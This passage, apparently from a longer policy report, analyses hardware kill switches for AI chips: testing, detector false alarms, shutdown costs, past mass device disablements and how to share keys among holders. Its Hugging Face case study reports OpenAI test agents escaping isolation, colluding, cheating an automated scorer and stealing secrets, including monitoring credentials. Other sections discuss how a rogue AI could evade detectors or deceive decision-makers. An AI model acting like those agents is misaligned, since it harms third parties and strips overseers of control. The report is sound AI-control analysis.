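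To test reception, the key holder could broadcast a harmless signed command that exercised the receiver and the signature check without triggering the switch. Each machine would record that it had accepted the command and report this over the internet. Machines on isolated networks could not report, so inspectors would have to visit a sample of them to check whether the command had arrived. Designers would also have to make sure that a fault could not turn the test command into a real one.

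A reversible switch can be tested much more realistically. ControlAI proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and penalizing anyone who does not comply. It compares these drills to the hourly test messages on the Moscow-Washington hotline. A hardware switch that disables machines could be tested on the same schedule. Each drill would show which known machines kept running, and which hospitals or other services failed because they depended on a machine that stopped.

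Ten minutes of drills a year is only 0.002 percent of the time, but the actual downtime would be longer because computers take time to restart and some would not restart at all. If one computer in 100,000 failed to restart, a drill on a billion computers would leave 10,000 out of service. The key holder should therefore begin with small groups of machines, which requires signed commands that can target them. Announced drills would also be easier than an emergency, because owners could prepare. A drill could not measure the switch's effect on machines that nobody knew an AI system was using.

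A switch that can both disable and destroy a computer could use the same receiver and signature check for both commands. Regular drills with the disabling command would then also test most of the destructive system. Engineers would only need to test the separate circuit that damages the chip, which they could do on samples.

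## Deciding when to fire

Drills can show that a kill switch works, but not when to use it. The switch can be a simple circuit that only checks whether a number or signature is correct. But no fixed circuit can decide whether an AI system has escaped, because that requires judging events on many networks at once. Frankel's missile controllers would at least have had radar to confirm a launch, whereas the spread of an AI system might look like ordinary network traffic or an ordinary hack.

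Wittkotter and Yampolskiy largely avoid the problem of deciding when to fire by assuming that people can detect early warning signs and that humanity's representatives already have a reliable way to consult each other and decide. A critic objects in an open response that a superintelligence would act openly only once it was convinced that people could no longer threaten it. If so, the first clear evidence would arrive too late for the switch to help.

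### The detection dilemma

In 2022, a forum discussion of Critch's pulse emitters turned to whether anyone could build a trustworthy detector for rogue AI. One participant noted that a program that plays noughts and crosses can be practically unhackable, because the task is so small. A detector has to process complicated data from systems that an attacker may control. The participant argued that it would have one of four weaknesses:

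1. It is imprecise and quick to fire, so it shuts down healthy computers almost immediately.
2. It is imprecise and slow to fire, so a rogue AI system can probably go unnoticed.
3. It is precise, but nobody ever updates it. Its designers would have had to solve a very hard problem without later corrections, and without testing their work on the newest AI systems.
4. It is precise because its designers keep updating it. An attacker can then target the updates or the people who write them.

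An engineer in the same discussion had argued that complexity matters less than how much of the system an attacker can control. A detector has to read whatever traffic arrives, so the engineer assumed that an attacker could take over the machines that read it, and tried to limit the damage:

1. Many computers each inspect a share of the traffic.
2. A computer that finds something suspicious can only fill in the fields of a fixed form. A separate, simple device encrypts the form and sends it to a supervisor.
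3. The supervisor is on an isolated network and accepts only these authenticated messages.
4. Each computer also sends a regular signal, perhaps 100 times a second, so the supervisor notices if one crashes.
5. A person reviews the alert and the traffic behind it before anything happens.

This is a good answer to part of the fourth problem. Somebody who corrupted an update could create false alerts or suppress real ones, but could not fire the switch without also deceiving the reviewer. The engineer conceded that the design does not make the detector more accurate. A hacked detector that raises no alert has the same effect as one that fails to recognise the AI system, so the scheme might not be worth building if the error rate were high. The engineer also doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any particular behaviour, since criminals, spies and security researchers break into computers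 too.

A designer could keep an old, fixed detector running alongside the updated one and let either alert the reviewer. A malicious update would then be less likely to stop alerts from both, but the reviewer would have to deal with false alarms from both.

### How often an alarm would be real

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare enough. Suppose that an emergency happens once in 10,000 months, that the detector notices 99 percent of emergencies, and that it gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the months without one. Over 10,000 months there would be about one real alarm and ten false ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is therefore:

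(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

The frequency of emergencies in this example is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table holds the detection rate at 99 percent and varies the other two figures.

| One emergency every | False alarms in 1% of months | False alarms in 0.1% of months | False alarms in 0.01% of months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 months (833 years) | 1% real | 9% real | 50% real |
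| 1,000 months (83 years) | 9% real | 50% real | 91% real |
| 100 months (8 years) | 50% real | 91% real | 99% real |

People who expect an AI system to escape within a decade and people who think it would take centuries could reasonably disagree about whether to believe the same alarm.

The detector's false alarm rate is hard to establish. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 0.1 percent a month, an operator would need about 3,000 months (250 years) without a false alarm. Running the detector on recorded traffic would be much faster, but the recordings would come from older AI systems and networks, so the rate might be different on current ones.

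Human review makes alarms much more reliable. If investigators confirm 95 percent of real alarms and 10 percent of false ones, a confirmed alarm in the original example would be real about 48 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent without review. This assumes that whatever caused the false alarm doesn't also mislead the investigators, which is doubtful if somebody is faking the evidence.

### When firing is worth the cost

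Firing the switch is worthwhile only if *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the emergency is real, *e* is the chance that firing stops it, *L* is the harm that stopping it would prevent, and *C* is the harm that firing would cause. If *p* is 9 percent and *e* is 84 percent, *L* has to be more than about 13 times *C*.

Waiting moves *p* and *e* in opposite directions. Investigation makes the evidence clearer, but the AI system may be copying itself in the meantime. With the 84 percent reach estimated earlier, the chance of stopping every copy would fall from 84 percent to 17 percent if one copy became ten during the investigation. Such a delay is more serious because, as Vermeer found, other tools may not work well after an AI system has spread worldwide.

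Over 10,000 months, firing at every alarm would cause about 11 shutdowns and give an 83 percent chance of stopping the one emergency, allowing for the chance that the detector misses it. Waiting for the investigators would cause only two shutdowns but would lower the chance of stopping the emergency to about 16 percent. On these figures, firing immediately is better only if *L* is more than about 14 times *C*.

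The harm of human extinction would easily pass this test if *p* is the probability of an emergency that could end in extinction. But most alarms, even real ones, would probably concern something smaller, such as an AI system that had stolen data. Combining the probability of *any* AI incident with the harm of the worst one makes almost every alarm seem to justify a global shutdown. The calculation also treats the 11 shutdowns as independent, but many owners would try to remove the switch after the first mistake, which would lower *e* before the real emergency came.

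### What a shutdown would cost

*C* depends mainly on which machines stop. The critic of Wittkotter and Yampolskiy points out that "infrastructure" could include combine harvesters, navigation satellites, car engines, railway points and factory robots. It also includes the machines needed to make more infrastructure, such as chip factories, circuit-board printers and the computers programmers use to build operating systems. The critic concludes, only half joking, that people could safely turn off little besides social media.

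These services also depend on one another. A hospital's backup generators need fuel deliveries, and the fuel supplier needs telephones and a way to get paid. Banks and telephone networks need electricity. Grid operators use computers and communications to balance supply and demand, so they would struggle to restart the grid without them. Chip factories would be slow to recover because a modern chip takes months to make, and a sudden stop can ruin unfinished chips.

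World economic output is roughly $300 billion a day. If a shutdown of all computers halted half of it for a week, the loss would be about $1 trillion, not counting deaths in hospitals, on roads and in homes without heat or water. A longer shutdown would probably cost more per day, as fuel, medicine and food ran out.

Exempting hospitals, grids and payment systems would lower *C*, but it would also give an AI system a list of computers that were certain to keep running, and attackers have often broken into such organisations. A switch limited to AI accelerators avoids most of this problem. Firing it would stop AI services and whatever depended on them. Today that would do much less harm than stopping everything, but the harm will grow as hospitals and utilities rely more on AI.

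### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

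The incident is a good test of whether anyone would have fired a kill switch in time, because OpenAI's technical report gives the times of both the agents' actions and the staff's decisions. The times below are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
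| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the public internet | OpenAI had not noticed |
| 11 July | Extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 and ran a command on its servers at 16:07 | OpenAI had not noticed |
| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off without knowing whose they were |
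| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | The companies compared stolen credentials and found the likely source |

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two days, and its source was discovered nine days after it began. A kill command aimed at the right machines would therefore have come about a week after the attack ended. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that autonomous AI agents were responsible but that it did not know which model they used. Anyone firing a kill switch then could have either stopped every AI accelerator or guessed at a target. Wrongly targeting another country could be dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging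 Face*, suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

OpenAI had better chances to stop the agents earlier. Its staff knew on 27 June that agents were using the software store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. By 5 July they knew that somebody had taken administrator control of the store. The detectors worked both times, but people decided that the testing could continue or resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time how significant the agents' communication was. This looks like the second weakness in the forum dilemma, with people causing the delay.

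OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since deployed, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company made this assessment when it already knew what to look for, and an alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

The attack on Hugging Face almost certainly did not justify firing a broadcast kill switch. The attack was real, so *p* was close to 1 for an AI break-in, but the harm was limited. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Even a one-day shutdown of the world's AI accelerators would have done far more harm than the attack.

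Firing a switch in every accelerator would have stopped the attackers, but also the AI model Hugging Face was using in its defence. The company first noticed the attack with the help of AI, then ran the model on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

A switch that stopped only OpenAI's tests would have been worth using on 27 June, when the main harm would have been a delayed experiment. There is some evidence that stopping the agents would have worked. Wijk and colleagues found that many runs, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified, ended early on 12 July for reasons they could not determine. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although other agents were still copying source code on 13 July.

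Finding every copy was difficult even inside one company. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July. Its staff were searching records on their own machines, which is much easier than searching computers around the world.

The activity on 19 July came closer to the situation a hardware switch is for. The agents gained control of part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI could still stop the tests, but agents that controlled the monitoring might have kept its staff from learning that they needed to.

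Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, predicts in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that the most advanced agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within six months. She also doubts that there will be another warning as clear as this incident, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. This is one person's judgement, but if she is right, a future key holder would have less evidence than this incident provided.

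### Automatic and human triggers

People may be too slow to stop an AI system that works at machine speed. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours on a weekend. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff stopped the tests five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents read the 956 secrets during that time.

OpenAI has a new rule to pause any activity that staff cannot clear within 30 minutes. Under that rule, the pause on 19 July would have been due at 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. Staff would still have needed to know which activity to pause, and OpenAI only later connected the alert with ExploitGym. The company is also working on a system that would end tests automatically if the people it alerts don't respond.

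Both measures make stopping the default when people are uncertain or absent. This is sensible for a single test or data centre, because a false alarm causes little disruption. A data centre that lost an hour to one false alarm each month would be out of service for about 0.14 percent of the year.

For a worldwide switch, the same default would be dangerous. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent a month, an automatic trigger would have an 11 percent chance of firing falsely at least once in ten years. If real emergencies occurred at a rate of one per 10,000 months, the chance of one in that time would be only 1.2 percent. An automatic trigger would also let anyone who could fake the signs of an escaped AI system set off the switch without knowing the kill code.

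An AI system might deceive the people who decide when to fire, and the critic of Wittkotter and Yampolskiy argues that it could fool any person or decision-making body. People might also hesitate, because firing is sure to cause harm and what it would prevent may never happen. But a person can telephone the developer, ask an independent laboratory to examine the evidence, or start with one building and see whether the activity stops. Automatic triggers are therefore best limited to small, reversible shutdowns, which would give people time to decide on anything larger.

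The people deciding whether to fire would decide faster if they had agreed beforehand on what evidence they needed. They might require, for example, that investigators find the AI system running on computers its developer doesn't control, and that the developer has tried and failed to stop it. The Hugging Face incident would not have met the second condition, since OpenAI was able to end the tests itself. A developer whose own monitoring had been compromised might wrongly report that the system was under control, so someone outside the company would have to be able to check that report.

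## Attacks and errors that have already disabled machines in bulk

Rules about when to fire cannot stop a command sent by mistake or by an intruder. There is no known broadcast kill switch to study, so the nearest evidence on false firing comes from other systems that can change many machines at once, such as those that deliver updates or manage a company's laptops. Five events since 2022 disabled thousands or millions of devices.

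| Event | Devices | Route of the command | Recovery | Main harm | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KA-SAT, 24 February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems | The operator's management network | More than a month for some customers | Lost internet access in Ukraine and across Europe | Western governments blamed Russia |
| US routers, 25–27 October 2023 | More than 600,000 | Malware | Only by replacing the router | Lost internet access at homes and small businesses | Unknown |
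| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | A routine software update | Hours to ten days for most | Cancelled flights, disrupted hospitals | CrowdStrike, with lawsuits continuing |
| Lebanon, 17–18 September 2024 | Thousands of pagers, and some handheld radios | A message to the pagers | None | Dozens of deaths, about 3,000 injuries | Israel |
| Stryker, 11 March 2026 | Almost 80,000, or over 200,000 according to the attackers | The company's device-management service | About four weeks | Late deliveries, some postponed operations | An Iran-linked group claimed it |

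### Intruders with genuine commands

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides broadband in Europe. On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker got into the network that controlled its customers' modems and sent the modems ordinary management commands that overwrote data they needed to connect. Viasat, the satellite's owner, says in *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) that most of the active modems in Ukraine went offline, along with many elsewhere. The main drop in connected modems across Europe took about 45 minutes. According to Aerospace America, two outside analyses agree with Viasat on how the attacker got in. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal reference work on cyber conflict, notes that Russia denies carrying out offensive cyber operations.

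The damage spread well beyond Ukraine. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating electricity.

Viasat found no damage to the modems' electronics and said that a factory reset would fully restore them. Updates over the satellite link restored some of them. But Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by 30 March, because a new modem was the quickest way to get many customers back online. Owners of AI accelerators would have a much stronger reason to wait for a repair, since each chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

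The US router attack was harder to reverse. The Hacker News (2024) quotes a report by the network company Lumen, which found that the attack left the routers "permanently inoperable" and that customers needed new hardware. Lumen did not name the internet provider, but the details closely match complaints from Windstream customers, according to Newsio's *Mystery malware destroys 600,000 routers from a single ISP during 72-hour span* (2024). One customer claimed to have lost more than $1,500, mostly in business. Security Boulevard's *'Pumpkin Eclipse'* (2024) raises the question of whether the routers were really destroyed. A technician with the right equipment might have revived some of them, but that would have made little difference to households that had to send their routers back.

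The attack on Stryker, a US medical technology company, most resembles the theft of a kill code, because the attackers used a function designed to erase devices. Stryker managed its staff's computers and phones through Microsoft's Intune service, which lets an administrator wipe a lost device remotely. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* reports an unnamed source's claim that intruders took over an administrator's account, created a second account with full powers, and wiped almost 80,000 devices within hours. Handala, a group that Cybersecurity Dive describes as Iran-backed, claimed the attack and said it had wiped more than 200,000 devices.

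Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) disclosed that the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, although early reports had described an attack without malware. The file could not spread, so the intruders reached other machines through the management service.

The wipe also made recovery harder. Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* cites employees who said it had erased personal phones enrolled in the service, including the login codes they needed for their accounts. Stryker's products kept working, but some patients who needed personalised implants had their operations postponed. According to MassDevice, the company reported on 9 April that its manufacturing, ordering and distribution were fully working again and that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter results.

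The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) responded by urging organisations to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices. That is sensible, but it works only if the first administrator can't appoint the second. If the unnamed source is right, Stryker's attackers had already created one powerful account and might have been able to create another.

In the KA-SAT and Stryker attacks, the commands came through the proper channel, so better authentication in the devices would not have stopped them. Both management systems had to stay online because staff used them for everyday work. A kill switch could be safer in this respect, because a key holder could keep the kill code on an isolated computer for years, out of reach of an intruder in the network. Regular drills with signed commands would weaken this protection unless they used a separate key that could not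 authorise a real shutdown.

### The CrowdStrike update

The largest of the five events was an accident. CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates on new methods of attack. CrowdStrike released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, and computers that came online after that were safe (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

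CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the error got through:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a detection feature that was defined as having 21 inputs. The program supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first few updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it.
3. The July update required a specific value. The software looked for an input that did not exist, read memory it should not have, and crashed Windows.

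An automatic checker had approved the update because it was also designed for 21 inputs. The mistake had been on customers' computers for about five months, through several successful updates, before anything triggered it.

The affected computers kept crashing when they restarted, and people had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. ITPro also reports that 97 percent of the affected devices were thought to be working by 24 July, which would leave about 255,000 still down after five days. CrowdStrike said that the number of its Windows sensors online by 29 July was about 99 percent of the number before the update. The difference was within the usual weekly variation, but the comparison included computers that had never crashed, so it does not show exactly how many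 of the affected computers had recovered.

Repairing a billion computers by hand after a worldwide shutdown would take 250 million hours of work at 15 minutes each. A million technicians working 40 hours a week would need more than six weeks, not counting travel. A reversible kill switch should therefore keep its own receiver running while the rest of the machine is locked, so that the key holder can broadcast a release code.

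The harm depended heavily on how well each organisation recovered. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United Airlines cancelled about 1,500. Delta put its losses at more than $500 million.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, looked for hospital services that had stopped responding over the internet. They detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. Of the 1,098 affected services they examined, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including access to records and scans and the monitoring of unborn babies. Among the outages they found by scanning hospitals' internet addresses, 58 percent ended within six hours and 8 percent lasted more than two days.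 They observed the hospitals only from outside, so they measured lost services rather than injuries or deaths. But their results show that a shutdown can reach patients even when it affects fewer than one in a hundred Windows machines, which matters when estimating the harm from firing a kill switch.

Courts have not yet decided who should pay for the CrowdStrike outage. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to try to prove that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta argues that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to the judge's summary quoted in Gizmodo. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta, and both cases were still pending in June 2026. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports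 that a federal judge dismissed claims by airline passengers and by CrowdStrike's shareholders. A key holder's liability for a false firing could be just as uncertain unless a law settled it beforehand.

Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many sites, had a similar accident in November 2025. A small, routine change made a configuration file larger than expected, and the file spread across the company's network and caused crashes. The crashes took websites offline but did not disable their visitors' computers.

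### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded after receiving a message. Handheld radios exploded the next day. Lebanese authorities reported that the explosions killed dozens of people, including two children, and injured about 3,000. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged approving the pager operation.

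Unlike the devices in the other cases, the pagers had a destructive function built in before their users received them. They injured people because they contained explosives, which a computer kill switch would not need. Such a switch could instead blow a fuse inside a chip, which would not directly hurt anyone nearby.

However, the sender of a broadcast command cannot see who is using each device. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, condemned the pager attack on the grounds that its planners could not have known who held each pager or what was around it. A kill command would raise the same problem if some of the targeted computers were running medical equipment, even if the circuit itself were harmless.

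The attack also showed that a buyer may know little about where a device comes from. The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, Gold Apollo, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. Hungary's government replied that the firm was a trading intermediary with no factory in the country. Lebanon then banned all pagers and handheld radios, tampered with or not, from flights out of Beirut.

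A government that wanted foreign buyers to accept a kill switch would have to overcome this distrust. Auditing the design and sample chips, as Petrie proposes, would help, but inspectors would find it much harder to prove that a chip with billions of transistors had no second, undisclosed switch. Nvidia has also argued that built-in kill switches would invite attack.

### Locks that people meant to use

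Some remote locks have worked as intended. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines ended up in Chechnya, where the thieves could not use them because they had been locked remotely. CNN relied on an anonymous source, who also said the thieves seemed to be looking for experts to bypass the lock, and that the parts would still be worth money.

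The dealer who locked those machines knew which ones were missing and had no legitimate users to worry about. Choosing targets would be much harder among computers that an AI system had secretly taken over, because their owners might still depend on them.

Intel Anti-Theft, a lock that Intel built into laptop hardware from around 2009, combined a kill command with a dead-man switch. A stolen laptop locked when it received a command over the internet, or when it failed to contact a server for a set time. Replacing the drive did not remove the lock. The owner could unlock a recovered laptop with a password.

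Intel closed the service in January 2015 and gave little public explanation. No independent study seems to have established whether it reduced theft. The closure created the same problem as a licensor shutting down, because any laptop with its timer still running would have locked itself unless somebody released it first.

The evidence for phone locks is better. In September 2013, Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops a thief from setting up a stolen iPhone as their own. Officials reported that over the next 12 months iPhone thefts fell by 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York, while smartphone thefts in London fell by half. The lock probably contributed, because in New York thefts of Apple devices fell in early 2014 while thefts of Samsung phones, most of which had no comparable lock, rose. A wider fall in crime may also account for some of the decline.

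The improvement did not last in London, where police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, almost three times as many as in 2020. Police have traced many of the phones to China. A locked phone still has valuable parts, and gangs have had years to find buyers. A kill switch could likewise become less of a deterrent as opponents learned to work around it.

Phone makers have kept their locks, partly because California has required them since 2015. The locks also cause little trouble, because each owner decides when to use one and a mistake usually affects a single phone that its owner can unlock. A broadcast kill switch has neither advantage, so the popularity of phone locks is weak evidence that people would accept one.

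### Estimating the risk for a kill switch

These events alone can't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar systems ran without trouble over the same period. Leaving out the pagers, which worked as their makers intended, there were four failures in about 4.6 years. If 1,000 update and management systems could have failed on this scale, each would have about a 2 percent chance of doing so in 20 years, or about 16 percent if there were only 100 such systems. The list of failures is probably incomplete, which would make both figures too low.

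Even a good estimate of that rate would not apply to a small, single-function hardwired circuit such as a hash lock, which only compares one number with another. The CrowdStrike error came from software that interpreted complicated instructions, and the attackers at KA-SAT and Stryker used systems designed to carry out many different commands.

Signed commands bring back some of the complexity, because a command that applies only to certain models or batches has several fields that the chip has to interpret correctly. If engineers tested only commands addressed to every chip, they could make an error like CrowdStrike's and discover in an emergency that the circuit misreads a list of models. CrowdStrike corrected its software within days, but a hardwired circuit would keep the error until its owner replaced the chip.

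CrowdStrike now sends each update to a small group of computers first and watches for problems before sending it to more. A key holder could unlock machines in the same way. In a real emergency, sending the kill command to a few hundred machines first could reveal that it was stopping the wrong model, but the delay would give the AI system more time to spread, and the first shutdown might warn it.

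## Who should hold the keys

Sending a kill command to a few hundred machines first can reveal a mistake, but it does not protect against a malicious key holder. Most technical proposals do not settle who should hold the keys. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats the question as out of scope but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement as options. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* lists the choice of custodians among its unsolved problems.

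### Five kinds of key holder

| Key holder | Who could misuse the switch | Who is open to coercion | Who could block a justified use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The company or a dishonest employee | Its managers, by their home government | The company, to protect its sales |
| Owner | Intruders in that owner's network | The owner's staff | Any owner, for its own machines |
| One government | That government, against rivals or opponents | Officials, by their superiors | That government, to protect its own AI projects |
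| Several governments | Any group large enough to meet the voting rule | Weak states, by powerful ones | Any group large enough to prevent agreement |
| Mixed body | Any group large enough to meet the voting rule | Members, by the countries they live in | Members who disagree |

A chip maker could hold the keys without any new institution, since it already installs cryptographic keys in its products. But it could use them against a customer in a commercial dispute. The New World's *Everyday philosophy kill switches* welcomes the locking of the tractors stolen from Melitopol, but relays the writer Cory Doctorow's warning that John Deere can switch off the machines it designed. In an emergency, a chip maker might also wait too long, because shutting down its customers' computers would cost it sales.

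Owners can do the least damage with the keys because each controls only its own machines. Operators already control MuleSoft's software switch for AI agents, which Axios described. But to stop an escaped AI system, every owner would have to decide separately to use its switch. A commenter on *Safeguarding Humanity* rules out relying on consumers, arguing that they have trouble keeping track of their own bank passwords. Many owners wouldn't know the AI system was on their machines, and some might be earning money from it.

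A single government can decide quickly and has intelligence services to investigate an alarm. The AI Kill Switch Act would also rely on one government's judgement. The main obstacle to this arrangement is foreign buyers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the leading AI countries have a reason to accept controls in their chips, because manufacturers could sell chips with auditable controls in more places. That is plausible for a control that every country can inspect, but a kill switch held by one foreign government would more likely drive buyers away.

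If several governments share the keys, no country has to trust a single rival, but any of them may refuse to act against its own data centres. A mixed body could also include chip makers, independent engineers and judges. Its members would have fewer interests in common, so a bribe or threat that worked on one might not work on another. For a worldwide switch, a mixed body with members from rival countries looks like the least bad choice, provided that no member can act alone.

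### Splitting the secret

A seven-member body needs a way to make the chips obey any four members but not three. Shamir's secret sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not.

Suppose the secret is 12 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer draws the line *y* = 12 + 5*x* and gives the three people its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27. The people with 17 and 27 can work out that the line rises by 5 at each step, so its height at *x* = 0 is 12. The person with 17 alone can't, because lines with many starting heights pass through that point. To require four people, the dealer uses a curve that takes four points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that fewer than the required number of shares reveal nothing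 about the secret.

The dealer knows the whole secret, though, and so does anyone who recombines the shares. Threshold signatures remove both weaknesses. The holders create their shares jointly, so the complete private key never exists in one place. To approve a command, each holder uses their share to compute a partial signature on that exact command. Any four partial signatures combine into one ordinary signature, which the chip checks against a single public key. Holders can therefore approve the shutdown of one chip model without letting anyone shut down other models.

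The holders can also admit new members by issuing new shares of the same key, without changing the chips. The old shares would still work with one another, so departing members have to destroy theirs, and nobody can prove that they kept no copy.

A hash lock can't check signatures, but a designer could give each of the seven holders a separate code, store all seven hashes in the chip, and make the circuit act on any four codes. The hashes take up only 224 bytes, and no dealer is necessary. However, a failed attempt permanently weakens the lock. If three holders broadcast their codes and no fourth holder does, anyone who recorded those codes needs only one more, from any of the other four holders.

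### How many holders should have to agree

The table compares the possible rules for seven independent holders. Each holder has a 5 percent chance of being hacked, bribed or coerced into supporting a false command, and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency. Under a *k*-of-7 rule, misuse takes at least *k* compromised holders, and the switch fails to fire if at least 8 − *k* are unreachable.

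| Holders who must agree | Chance of misuse | Chance of failure to fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 30% | 0.00001% |
| 2 of 7 | 4.4% | 0.0006% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00001% | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | Less than 0.0000001% | 52% |

For the 4-of-7 rule, the chance that an attacker controls exactly four holders is 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³, or about 0.019 percent, where 35 is the number of ways to choose four holders from seven. The chance of controlling five or more adds almost nothing.

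Both extremes in the table are bad. A 1-of-7 rule lets the most nervous holder decide for everyone, even if all seven are honest. A 7-of-7 rule would fail more often than it worked. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports a failure of the second kind at the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for cryptography researchers. Three trustees each held part of the key to an online election, and decrypting the result required all three parts. One trustee irretrievably lost his, so nobody could learn the result. The association decided to repeat the vote with a 2-of-3 rule, which survives one lost part but lets two trustees collude.

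Requiring four of the seven holders instead of three lowers the chance of misuse by 0.36 percentage points and raises the chance of failure to fire by 0.26 points. But failure to fire matters only in an emergency. If the chance of an emergency is 10 percent over the same period, and firing would stop it, the 3-of-7 rule is better only if an unstopped emergency would be more than about 14 times as harmful as a false firing. People who think human extinction is at stake would choose three or fewer.

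The risk also depends on how long the holders keep the same shares. If 5 percent is the annual risk and nobody notices the compromises, each holder has a 40 percent chance of compromise after ten years, and the chance of misuse under the 4-of-7 rule rises from 0.02 percent to 29 percent. The holders can prevent most of this increase by replacing their shares every year with new ones that cannot be combined with the old. An attacker would then have to compromise four holders in the same year, and the ten-year risk would be about 0.2 percent.

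### When the holders are not independent

These small percentages come from multiplying separate risks, so a single cause that affects several holders at once can overwhelm them.

**Shared software.** Suppose all seven keyholders use the same signing device, and there is a 1 percent chance that it contains a flaw an attacker can exploit on every copy. The chance of misuse under the 4-of-7 rule then rises from 0.02 percent to about 1 percent. Using devices from different manufacturers would help, as long as they don't all run the same signing program.

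Three key holders might come from allied governments that refuse to act against one another's data centres. A command against those data centres would then need all four other holders, and its chance of failure would rise from 0.3 percent to 34 percent.

If four holders live in the same country, its government can obtain all four approvals with one threat. A 5 percent chance that it does so makes the risk of misuse 5 percent, regardless of the figure in the table. The holders' nationality matters less here than where they, their families and their equipment are.

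An emergency would weaken the holders' independence further, because an AI system that wanted to prevent a shutdown would have a reason to target all of them at once. Keeping their names secret would make this harder, which is why *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes anonymous holders. A reply in the discussion argues that nobody can credibly threaten people they can't identify. But the public can't check that anonymous holders are independent, or remove one who isn't.

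### Refusal as a trigger

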